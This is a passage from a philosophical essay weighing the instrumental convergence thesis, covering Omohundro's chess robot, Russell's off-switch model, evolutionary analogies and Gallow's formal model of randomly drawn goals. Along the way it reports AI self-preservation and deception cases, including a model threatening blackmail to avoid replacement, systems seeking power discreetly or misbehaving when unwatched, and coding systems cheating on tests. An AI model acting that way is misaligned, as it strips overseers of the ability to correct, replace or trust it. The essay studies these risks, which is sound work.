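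The tomato and Lego examples give much less support to the second premise. A robot with a bucket on its head has found an easy way to score, but it hasn't tried to stop anyone from taking the bucket off. As of June 2026, Thorstad judged that no known case of goal misgeneralisation came close to what the catastrophic claim requires, and that many of the examples depended on very simple systems. He expects the problem to shrink as training covers more situations. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, as a system does in a well-known thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

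That reply is good evidence that a language model understands that nobody wants such a cure, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do. The worry about misgeneralised goals is that a system could understand exactly what its developers wanted and still have learned in training to pursue a different goal. If the orthogonality thesis is true, its understanding won't prevent that. Thorstad's examples do lower the probability that a capable system would take a crude instruction literally, which was the older worry.

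*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* suggests a way to support the second premise without circular reasoning. Power-seeking often leads to outcomes that developers reward. If they punish it whenever they see it, training may end up rewarding systems that seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely. This argument still assumes that power is useful, but it explains why systems would pursue it by pointing to training, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, rather than to a definition of rationality. The resulting prediction is more modest than the catastrophic claim, because training can directly reinforce only as much power-seeking as the training environment allows and rewards. Whether a system would go much further given the opportunity depends on how it generalises.

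## Arguments from analogy: chess machines, evolved animals, people and ideal agents

Nobody can yet observe a superintelligent system, so defenders and critics of the thesis both reason by analogy with chess machines, apes, ambitious people and the perfectly rational agent of economics. An analogy works only if both things share the feature that causes the result. For example, dolphins swim fast like sharks, which is a reason to expect them to be streamlined too, but not to expect them to have gills. These analogies therefore support the thesis only if an AI system would share the feature that makes its counterpart pursue survival, resources or power.

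### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro's chess robot does more than try to avoid being switched off. It robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors, and breaks into other people's computers to get more computing power. It resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it looks for a way to stop him permanently, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

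Real chess programs do none of this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research project in Utrecht, argues that this is because designers define a chess program's search space, the set of positions and moves it can consider. The program's goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power will improve its moves but won't lead it to rob a bank. A defender could imagine a chess algorithm with a wider search space, but the post calls this begging the question. For example, nobody should be surprised if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants kills its opponent after being taught chess.

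This is right about chess programs, so they don't support Omohundro's prediction. His robot is dangerous because it combines several features: its goal covers games far into the future, it models itself as a machine that somebody can unplug, it can act away from the board, and it does whatever scores highest. A chess program has a similar goal but lacks these features. Still, the post goes too far in calling the dangerous behaviour impossible by definition. Developers widen search spaces on purpose, because an assistant that can send emails and run commands is more useful than one that can't. Whether a system has that wider range of actions is a fact about its design, so a defender can cite it without circular reasoning. The chess robot example is probably best read as a deduction about an imaginary machine, with chess chosen to show that the goal itself can be harmless.

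Omohundro relies on analogy when he answers people who accuse him of anthropomorphism. He says the drives apply to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including "biological minds, committees, companies, insect hives, bacteria". But these things protect themselves for different reasons. A bacterium moves away from poison because bacteria that didn't do so left fewer descendants, not because it has reasoned that it must survive to achieve anything. A company is a closer match, since the people who run it do reason from ends to means, but they also want salaries and promotions. The list is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests, because much of it shows what natural selection does, and an AI system might not have been through anything similar.

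Omohundro also compares the robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He cites estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population, 20 per cent of prisoners and more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. The robot does share the relevant feature, because Omohundro gave it no concern for anybody. But the figures can also be read as reassuring. If one person in 150 is in prison, imprisoned sociopaths are about 0.13 per cent of the population, or only one sociopath in thirty. Omohundro credits laws and their enforcement with usually keeping sociopaths from causing harm, and he wants a similar structure for AI systems. Laws work on humans partly because no sociopath is stronger than the police, and we can't assume the same about a much more capable agent.

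### Animals and the survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argue that people expect AI to seek dominance because of our own history as primates, in which intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and reproduce. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection. They say intelligence alone no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, while males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly says that women are a highly advanced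 form of intelligence that evolved without the defect of becoming "ruthless conquistadors".

This is a good reply to anyone who reasons directly from animals to machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, seemed to do so when he described a test in which a chatbot learned of plans to shut it down. He concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But when Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered instead that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. That argument doesn't require the chatbot to be like us in any other way.

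The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the same argument to LeCun in a Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving between states and the rewards. In Russell's example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot will necessarily press the button, however small the chance that the human would have interfered, and that it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

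We can write this down. Let the coffee be worth 1, let *q* be the probability that the human would switch the robot off before the coffee arrives, and let *c* be whatever pressing the button costs the robot, by the standard of its own goals:

EU(press) = 1 − c

EU(leave alone) = 1 − q

The robot presses the button if *c* is smaller than *q*. In Russell's world *c* is zero, so any chance of interference is enough to make the robot press it. But if *q* is 1 per cent, a penalty of 0.02 for harming people would stop the robot. So would a 2 per cent chance that pressing the button provokes retaliation that prevents the robot from delivering the coffee.

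Zador's objection is essentially that *c* isn't zero. A robot that isn't omnipotent has to worry about retaliation, and an omnipotent one could just put a force field around its off-switch. Russell replied that this is like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something we are trying to avoid. Zador thought a better comparison was solving X + Y = 4, where 642 and −638 are a solution but not a likely one.

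I think Russell and Zador were each right about a different question. Russell needed only one model in which an agent protects itself without an evolved instinct, and he had one. Zador was right that we can't infer from the model how often real situations resemble it.

Most of LeCun's replies accept Russell's reasoning but deny that it will matter. He said that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived, and that only a fool would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared such a machine to a car without brakes, which would also kill people but which nobody builds. In the one reply that attacks the reasoning itself, he argued that instrumental subgoals must be much weaker than hardwired drives, because otherwise we would see orangutans and other non-social animals trying to dominate.

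Orangutans are the right kind of evidence, since they are intelligent and have goals that more food or territory would serve. But a solitary animal may gain little from dominating others, or may be unable to plan far enough ahead to see the benefit. Orangutans would count against the thesis only if they recognised that dominance was worth the trouble and still ignored it. Both orangutans and women try to stay alive, so we learn little about self-preservation from either comparison.

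Maarten Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) makes a more careful version of the evolutionary objection. He argues that the word "goal" misleads us. An animal's goals persist from one situation to the next because natural selection favoured creatures that kept themselves alive. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, or even one move, and no chess engine resists shutdown when it is about to checkmate its opponent. Boudry sees no reason to expect persistent goals in AI systems unless we breed them under blind selection.

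Boudry thinks AI development is more like the domestication of animals than natural selection, because breeders decide which animals reproduce and select for friendliness and obedience. He and Simon Friederich developed this comparison in *The Selfish Machine*, in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between developers already exposes AI systems to natural selection. Boudry accepts that real Darwinian competition would produce dangerous machines. He also worries about systems that escape and copy themselves, much as domestic animals go feral.

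Domestication does resemble training in an important way, because in both cases people select for behaviour they like. But a shepherd can see nearly everything a sheepdog does, and a bad sheepdog can't do much damage. Developers of a highly capable system might have neither advantage. If they can reward only the obedience they see, they may also select for systems that misbehave when nobody is looking.

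Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also draw on evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but their argument doesn't require AI systems to inherit an animal's instincts. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food, invent sweeteners without calories and use contraception. Training might likewise produce systems that pursue something other than what their developers rewarded. Pointing out that AI systems didn't evolve doesn't answer this argument, because the analogy depends on a process that selects for results without specifying goals directly, and training is also such a process.

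The comparison with evolution may overstate how far a system's goals will stray, because developers, unlike natural selection, can choose the training data, watch what happens and change the rewards. Even if the goals do stray far, that only makes the final goals strange. A defender still needs the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that a system with strange goals would pursue power.

Russell's "gorilla problem" is essentially the chimpanzee argument that Carlsmith described, and it has a similar gap. A superintelligent machine would have the same kind of advantage over us that we have over gorillas, but the comparison doesn't show what the machine would want to do with us.

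### People who want money and power

People seem to be better evidence for the thesis, because most of them want money despite having many different final goals, but they could want it for several reasons. The thesis relies on one of these, that money can be exchanged for almost anything. Money also brings status, which people may want for its own sake because their ancestors benefited from it. An AI system might share only the first reason, and we can't tell from human behaviour how much people would want money for that reason alone.

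*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, notes that some people don't want to improve themselves in his sense. The Puritan John Cotton thought that learning and wit made a person more fit to act for Satan. Other people sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures, or reject high-powered careers. If Omohundro counts people who seek self-improvement as evidence for his view, he should count these people as evidence against it. The assessment concludes that he must be assuming either that superintelligent AI systems would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary people would acquire the drives he describes if they became superintelligent.

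The second assumption has some plausibility. Someone who turns down a demanding career to spend time with her children might accept the influence it would bring if it took none of her time. But this is a prediction about how people would behave under conditions nobody has observed, so it needs support from evidence other than human behaviour.

The mathematician Olle Häggström also counts "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four challenges to the theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). He finds the challenges far from conclusive, but thinks they justify caution about the theory's predictions. A podcast interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), also covers problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals.

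That distinction would cause trouble because a means can become an end. Someone might start saving to buy a house and, twenty years later, still be saving because she likes to watch the balance grow. An observer who sees only her bank statements can't tell when her goal changed, and can't use them to show what an agent with fixed final goals would do. Häggström asked in an earlier blog post, *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014), whether human values might be fundamentally incoherent. If they are, people are a poor model of an agent with well-defined final goals, whichever side uses the analogy.

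Gallow also has a more general objection to using people as a guide. If the orthogonality thesis is true, human goals are a tiny sample of the goals an intelligent agent might have. Gallow argues that we therefore shouldn't test the convergence thesis by thinking of a few goals and asking whether they would justify acquiring resources. He calls this an illicit form of anthropomorphism, because it projects human-like desires onto an alien intelligence. The charge is awkward for defenders of the thesis, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both warn against anthropomorphism.

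The warning also limits what Gallow can conclude from his own example of the philosopher who doesn't try to become a billionaire. One case is enough to show that an agent can decline to pursue something useful, but not how often other minds would decline, since the philosopher's dislike of wasted years is a human desire too.

Critics who draw an analogy with decent people face the same difficulty. LeCun pointed out that we have long taught children how to behave, and that laws restrain adults, companies and governments. But teaching works on children who already care what their parents think, and laws work on people who can't overpower the authorities. LeCun also expects machines to be easier to control than people because we can modify their objectives directly. If developers can do that reliably, it is a real advantage that doesn't depend on machines being like children.

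Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the thread, agreed that we have more control over machines. But he worried that more capable agents find it easier to exploit gaps between the rules and what we want, and that their mistakes do more harm. Russell gave the example of the fossil-fuel industry, which he said had begun planning for global warming decades ago and outwitted everyone else in pursuit of profit. LeCun cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell answered that a very powerful platform had been given the wrong objective in the first place. Companies resemble the feared AI systems in having a simple objective and a lot of power, but their plans are carried out by people, who have ordinary human motives.

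It is not necessarily reassuring if AI systems turn out not to resemble us. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that people find it harder to predict how alien motives will apply in a particular case. Critics who object to projecting human ambition onto machines also shouldn't assume that machines will have human decency.

### The ideal maximiser and the trained system

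The expected-utility maximiser may be a bad model of trained systems. Richard Ngo argued this in an online exchange with Turner, who had proved theorems about power-seeking by optimal agents. An optimal policy chooses the best possible action in every situation. Ngo said that in anything like the real world, such a policy would be absurdly complex and need infinite computing power. For example, a human with the best possible brain for reproduction would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do.

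Turner compared his work to the physicist's joke about a spherical cow, arguing that it is better to start with a simplified cow and add the details that matter than to refuse to think about spherical cows. Ngo replied that Turner could model the cow as a sphere only by making its weight infinite. He said the model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but actually predicted that it would swallow the hill.

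Turner's best answer was that we can often rule out behaviour without knowing what is optimal. He can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but he can predict that Kasparov won't let him deliver checkmate in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that an agent can achieve most goals better if it stays switched on, then a more intelligent agent can see it too, even if it isn't infinitely intelligent.

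This deals with the infinite weight, but it relies on another similarity. We can predict Kasparov because he wants to win and chooses his moves accordingly. Ngo doubted that training would produce agents like that. A system's learned goals may be very different from the rewards its developers used, and neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. Such a system could do well in training without developing convergent instrumental goals.

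Turner agreed that this was important. He later went further and said he had been "very wrong" to resist Ngo's point about optimal policies. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan internally towards their own goals. So the idealisation may be useful for predicting what planners do, but we need other evidence to know whether training produces them.

Omohundro extends his argument from ideal agents to limited ones by imagining a fully rational "shaper" that picks the best system it can, given a limited amount of computing power. With very little computing power, the best choice is a system that always does the same thing. With more, it is one that responds to its surroundings, then one that learns, then one that plans, and eventually one that redesigns itself. He thinks the basic drives apply to these limited systems almost as strongly as to ideal agents, and points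 out that even simple insects avoid predators.

But the shaper picks a system that serves the shaper's goals. Insects avoid predators because evolution, their shaper, selected for survival. A developer who wanted a working off-switch would pick a system that let people use it. Misalignment is a worry because real developers can't simply pick the system they want. Still, because the result depends on the shaper's goals, Omohundro's progression alone doesn't show that limited systems will protect themselves against their makers.

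Critics also idealise when they treat current systems as a model of future ones. LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. In 2026, Boudry wrote that language models respond only when queried and are completely indifferent to interruption. That indifference may come from having short tasks and no lasting objective. If so, it may disappear when developers build agents that work on long projects and control other software, and chatbots would then be no better a guide to those agents than chess programs are to Omohundro's robot.

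Boudry's explanation of one test is also a problem for the evolutionary objection. In a simulated company, the language model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled a plan to replace it. Boudry argues that the model was continuing a story in the way suggested by its training data, which is full of people who lie and scheme. If he is right, a system can behave like an evolved creature without having evolved, because it learned from the writing of creatures that did. Boudry accepts that this behaviour is dangerous enough to justify keeping current agents away from people's emails and bank accounts. But the threat would support the instrumental convergence thesis only if the model made it after working out that being replaced would stop it from achieving its goal, and for that reason.

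## Arguments from examples, and what randomly drawn goals would do

Writing about the thesis often uses the same three goals: making paperclips, calculating the digits of pi, and settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In each story, a superintelligent system has only that goal, finds that more matter and energy would help, and takes them from us. In Bostrom's 2014 book, the system working on the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. The examples are meant to show that a system with almost any other goal would do much the same. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) summarises the idea as the claim that power, resources and survival help with any goal, "including trivial goals such as paperclip production".

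### From paperclips to most goals

Writers also use the same examples to explain the orthogonality thesis, which is easier to support with examples. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions paperclips and decimals of pi when it explains that a very intelligent system won't necessarily realise that such a goal is dumb and take up art instead. Orthogonality is a claim about which agents are possible, so one conceivable system is enough to make that point. The convergence thesis is about a wide range of goals, so examples support it only if they are typical of those goals, and writers didn't choose paperclips for being typical.

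A hard case for the instrumental convergence thesis would be a goal that needs very little, such as finishing today's crossword, being at a sister's wedding, or Gallow's errand of fetching a quart of milk. A defender might offer paperclips as a hard case, arguing that if such a silly, harmless aim leads to disaster, weightier aims surely will too. But making paperclips, though trivial, is as open-ended as calculating digits of pi. The Riemann hypothesis looks different because a proof would finish the job, but nobody knows how much computing a proof needs, and a system that cares about nothing else could go on checking its proof for mistakes forever.

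*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that the three examples treat the agent as a unitary optimiser, whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals, whereas humans and other evolved agents don't have a single utility function. This doesn't show that AI systems will have many goals, but it does mean that the examples are alike in a second way that affects the result.

Defenders can fairly reply that the examples only illustrate Bostrom's general reasons for each item on his list. But those reasons support only the usefulness claim, and the examples make the step to the pursuit claim look easier than it is. A paperclip maker has the whole future to make up for the time and resources it spends building a better factory, while someone doing today's crossword has little time to benefit from that kind of preparation.

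Adding more examples wouldn't help much, because it isn't clear what "most goals" means. There are infinitely many goals of the form "make as many of these as possible" and infinitely many of the form "make exactly twelve of these and stop", so counting can't show that either kind is more common. Saying "most" requires a measure, a rule for how much weight each set of goals gets, and different rules give different answers. Tarsney and Gallow both supply a measure by drawing an agent's goals at random.

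### Diagnostic dilution

Even a sensible measure over all goals could be the wrong one for a particular system. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a 2025 forum post about an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this mistake "diagnostic dilution". It gives the example of guessing how many children someone has before you meet them. The answer is a non-negative 32-bit integer, a common computer format for whole numbers, and more than 99.9 per cent of those integers are above a million. If you treated them all as equally likely, you would reach the absurd conclusion that the person probably has over a million children.

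Diagnostic dilution means replacing what we know with something weaker that follows from it, then drawing a conclusion that depends on ignoring what we originally knew. Suppose X is "this number counts somebody's children", Y is "this number is a non-negative 32-bit integer" and A is "this number is above a million". X implies Y, and P(A | Y) is close to 1 if all such integers are equally likely. But we know X, so we should use P(A | X), which is zero. The mistake can be harmless. A doctor can prescribe medicines, and someone who can prescribe medicines can probably prescribe Ozempic. If we start with a vet instead, the same reasoning gives a false conclusion.

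The post offers its own simplified version of MIRI's argument:

1. An AI system builds football stadiums on its own.
2. Such a system will show a lot of goal-directed behaviour.
3. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them.
4. So the stadium builder will probably try to eliminate agents that threaten it.

We accept step 2 by imagining the system at work. It has to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners, and spend its money on finishing the stadium rather than on an amazing statue out front. But imagining this doesn't reveal any need to eliminate anybody. We reach that conclusion in step 3 by setting the stadium aside and considering what goal-directed systems do in general.

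One commenter replied with some algebra. If X implies Y, then

P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X)

Suppose 99 per cent of goal-directed systems would eliminate threats, but half of stadium builders wouldn't. Then stadium builders make up at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 2 per cent of goal-directed systems. So forgetting the stadium can mislead us this badly only if stadium builders, or whatever wider class they represent, are a rare kind of goal-directed system. The commenter thought that systems which carry out long projects were the standard kind. The post's author replied that agents with any particular project are a tiny part of the space of goal-directed agents, and that the two classes come from different thought experiments. One is about useful things people would want AI to do and the other is about agents in general, so a kind of system that is common in the first may be very rare in the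 second.

The algebra is right, but it can reassure defenders of the thesis only once someone has established the 99 per cent figure, which is roughly what the paperclip stories were supposed to do.

The stadium example is also convenient because a stadium is eventually finished. The commenter who offered the algebra had earlier asked what would happen if the system had to run the stadium for maximum income, with no end date. Taking over the global economy would then sound like a much better idea. The commenter also imagined developers who want a system to build stadiums legally but accidentally give it the goal of building them by any means, so it threatens the mayor to get a permit. The author objected that this assumes a system with a stadium-building *goal*, when all that had been granted was a system that builds stadiums.

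The post considers two ways to repair MIRI's argument. The system might have to build while under attack and so need to deal with threats, though it could do that and still obey legitimate authorities. Or a capable system that shows some signs of goal-directedness might pick up the rest by generalising. The author doubts this, because a team of specialised AI systems, each proven on smaller jobs, could build a stadium without doing so. He had also used coding systems that sometimes cheated on tests, but had never seen one try to talk users into easier specifications. That is one person's experience with systems from 2025, so it is weak evidence about their successors. His main demand is more modest and seems right. Anyone who relies on this kind of generalisation should include it among the premises, as a claim about machine learning that people can test.

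### Drawing goals at random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about what a system wants. His model tests whether this ignorance is enough to support the thesis. It can't predict how real systems will behave, because it sets aside the likelihood that a system trained for a task would want to do that task.

In the model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, as far as Sia can tell, and there are finitely many worlds. Her utility function, D(W), measures how well world W satisfies her desires, and P_A(W) is the probability of W supposing that she performs act A. She maximises expected utility.

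Gallow fixes the decision and draws her desires from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- *No favourites.* We expect every world to satisfy her desires equally well. Call this expected level μ.
- *Symmetry.* For each world, a value of at least μ + x is as likely as a value of at most μ − x.
- *Independence.* Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

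An appendix adds a technical condition that makes exact ties between worlds vanishingly unlikely. Gallow then counts an act as convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts. This is a low bar, since an act she has a 2 per cent chance of choosing from a hundred options would meet it.

The results depend on how finely the model divides up worlds. Suppose a vending machine has buttons for tea, coffee and soup, and a fourth button that delivers one of the three at random. If worlds differ only in which drink comes out, no desires can make the fourth button better than all the others, because Sia's favourite drink has its own button. Gallow calls this a small-world decision, since the same world could result from different acts. In a grand-world decision, worlds include enough detail about her choice or its near-term consequences that no world could result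 from two different acts. Sia might then prefer a surprise, which could make the fourth button best.

Many earlier formal treatments start with small worlds, but Gallow uses grand worlds because real agents live in one. If Sia loves calculating pi, we should allow that she may prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to repurpose everyone's atoms. Using grand worlds makes convergence harder to find, because it allows desires that have little to do with means and ends, such as a desire never to have pressed a certain button.

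He proves five results about one-off decisions:

| Proposition | What it claims | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first over the second, and infinitely many favour the second over the first. | Any one-off decision |
| 2 | For every available act, infinitely many desires make it better than all the alternatives. | Grand worlds |
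| 3 | Randomly drawn desires are as likely to favour A over B as B over A. | Any one-off decision |
| 4 | The less an act leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it. | Grand worlds, with desires drawn from a normal distribution |
| 5 | From a menu of n acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). | Grand worlds |

The first two results need only a simple construction. To make A better than B, we can pick some worlds that A makes more likely and suppose that Sia likes them more than the rest. In a grand-world decision, she can like every world in which she chooses A. These results show why nobody can settle the thesis by listing goals on each side. As Gallow points out, they don't threaten the thesis itself, because it is about what an agent is *likely* to do.

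Proposition 3 is true because any desires Sia might have can be flipped around μ, so that a world she liked 5 points more than average becomes one she likes 5 points less. Under Gallow's conditions, the flipped desires are just as likely as the originals, and flipping reverses every preference between two acts. So Sia is as likely to prefer seizing a power station over leaving it alone as she is to prefer leaving it alone.

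This also limits convergence. Sia chooses an act only if she prefers it to every alternative, and there is only an even chance that she prefers it to any given one. So in a one-off decision, she has at most a 50 per cent chance of choosing any particular act.

Below that ceiling, the chances can differ. Suppose her desires for all worlds come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about the expected utility of A then has a standard deviation of

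σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act is certain to lead to one world. If the act could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability, it is σ × √(4 × 1/16), or σ/2. The expected utility of the uncertain act is an average of four random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. When there are at least three acts to choose from, the certain act is therefore more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. Gallow illustrates this with three acts that leave different amounts to chance. Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, which is close to picking at random.

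Proposition 5 guarantees each act a minimum chance, but this soon becomes very small as the number of acts grows. It is 25 per cent with three acts, 12.5 per cent with four, and about 0.2 per cent with ten.

### Choices made in several steps

Most items on Bostrom's list are preparations for something later, so a one-off decision is a poor test of them. Gallow therefore also looks at decisions with several stages, and distinguishes two ways of making them. A *resolute* Sia chooses the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks worthwhile when she reaches it. A *sophisticated* Sia first works out what she would do at the last stage, takes that as given, and reasons backwards to the first.

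The difference between sophisticated and resolute agents can be large. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia wants only paperclips, and a predictor who is never wrong has already given her 100 if it foresaw that she would later hand one over. Before she decides whether to do so, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. This version of Sia chooses whatever act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. Once she knew the prediction, handing over a paperclip would only leave her with one fewer, so she would refuse, and the predictor would have foreseen that and given her nothing. A sophisticated Sia therefore gives up 90 to avoid hearing the prediction, then hands one over and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia hears the prediction, hands one over anyway, as planned, and ends up with 99. A sophisticated agent that can bind its future self to a plan behaves like a resolute one.

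Gallow needs the distinction because he derives his results differently for the two kinds of agent. A resolute Sia makes a single choice among whole plans instead of acts, so the five propositions still apply, although many plans can share a first step.

Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Each of the five possible plans is certain to lead to a different prize, so each has a 20 per cent chance of being best. Four of them begin with waiting, so a resolute Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 80 per cent. A sophisticated Sia is also likely to wait, because she compares today's prize with the best of the four still to come. Gallow describes this as a bias towards choices that allow more choices later.

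The bias towards keeping one's desires works similarly. Suppose Sia will soon choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her present desires, she will get whichever prize she now likes better. So she is comparing getting *a* with changed desires to the better of two other outcomes. If the values she assigns to all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three, even though the model allows her to care about the change itself.

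Gallow doesn't think this holds in every decision. In one exception, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. She can press the left button every other time if she lets her desires change, but never if she insists on keeping them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. However, Gallow assumes that Sia judges the future by her present desires, and that paper disputes this assumption.

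### Why survival and resources drop out

Gallow derives the remaining bias, towards acts that leave less to chance, from Proposition 4. Of the three biases, only the one towards keeping one's desires matches an item on Bostrom's list. Gallow sees no general reason why getting resources, better technology or a better mind would leave less to chance, and some reason to expect the opposite. Sia can't easily predict what choices she will make once she is cleverer. If she is a new and disruptive presence in the world, her survival may also make the future harder to predict than her death would.

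Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, responds to a reader who suggested, when he first published the argument online, that an agent with this bias would eliminate other agents, since that would make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that the world might be more predictable afterwards, but the plan for getting there would depend on how people responded, which is hard to foresee. He added that other agents also force Sia to make decisions, so a world without them might offer her fewer choices.

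Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to answer the same reader's belief that a bias towards having more choices must favour survival and resources, since a dead agent makes no choices. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game stops after five pulls, she has six possible plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. A resolute Sia who was equally likely to favour any plan would have about an 83 per cent chance of pulling it at least once. The riskier plans leave more to chance, which makes her less likely to favour them, but Gallow still expects her to be much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

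The game shows that having more choices isn't the same as staying alive, but not that the two often conflict, because few situations reward an agent with extra choices for risking its life. Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false" because, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a randomly motivated agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of situations, and a few exceptions don't refute it. Gallow draws the goals from a probability distribution, but he still picks the decisions by hand. He acknowledges this gap, saying that he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face.

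His argument about the size of the effects is stronger. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still be very unlikely to exterminate humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about how strongly an agent wants power. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

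### The missing preparatory step

Another reader of the draft made the more basic complaint that Gallow's one-off decisions don't include anything like improving technology or gathering resources. An agent does those things to put itself in a better position later, so a model with no later choices can't test them. Gallow pointed to his treatment of sequential choice, and repeated that a resolute Sia with random desires is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse.

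The reader accepted this but argued that it answers the wrong question. Sia is as likely to prefer a plan that makes a million small changes to the world as one that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 bigger changes. But almost all of the *best* plans could still begin with improving technology.

A small example makes this clear. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, each equally likely to be Sia's favourite, and each with exactly one plan that leads to it. She can reach one of them directly. She can reach the other nine only if she first improves her technology. Then:

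P(a given plan beats another given plan) = 1/2

P(a given plan is best) = 1/10

P(the best plan begins with "improve technology") = 9 × 1/10 = 90%

Any two complete plans are evenly matched, as Proposition 3 requires, but Sia will nearly always take the same first step. The reader therefore suggested applying Gallow's 1/n test to first steps instead of complete plans. With two possible first steps, Sia would take each one 50 per cent of the time by chance, so taking one of them 90 per cent of the time is strong convergence.

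Gallow sometimes draws more from Proposition 3 than it supports. When someone asked whether almost any goal apart from suicide would favour survival, he said that a self-preservation plan is as likely to be worse than any other given plan as to be better. That is true of each pair of plans, but it leaves open whether most of the best plans involve staying alive.

Gallow can accept the arithmetic, because the example has the same structure as his prize game, with "improve technology" in place of "wait". He already counts this effect as a bias towards having more choices later. But he can dispute the nine-to-one split, which is an assumption about the world. If developing the technology used up time or materials that nine of the ten outcomes require, 90 per cent of the best plans would begin by not developing it. He can also say that plans involving new technology leave more to chance, which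 makes each of them less likely to be best. In the exchange, he said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's scenario.

The reader then tried to remove both biases. In the revised scenario, everything is predictable, and improving technology doesn't give Sia any more options. It only makes each change to the world ten times as large. The reader still expected most random agents to improve their technology first.

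This is wrong if Sia's desires meet Gallow's conditions and all come from the same distribution. When every step has n options, each first step begins the same number of plans, and every plan is equally likely to be best. The best plan therefore has a 1/n chance of starting with improving technology. The result depends entirely on how one draws the desires, not just a little, as the reader conceded, because bigger changes are an advantage only if Sia values similar worlds similarly.

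Her desires can be pictured as a landscape in which the height of each spot is how much she likes it. If the heights of neighbouring spots are unrelated, a hundred spots in one field are as likely to include a very high one as a hundred spots spread across a county. In a real landscape, the whole field is at about the same height and the county has hills, so being able to travel further gives her a better chance of reaching a very high spot.

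### Should similar worlds get similar values?

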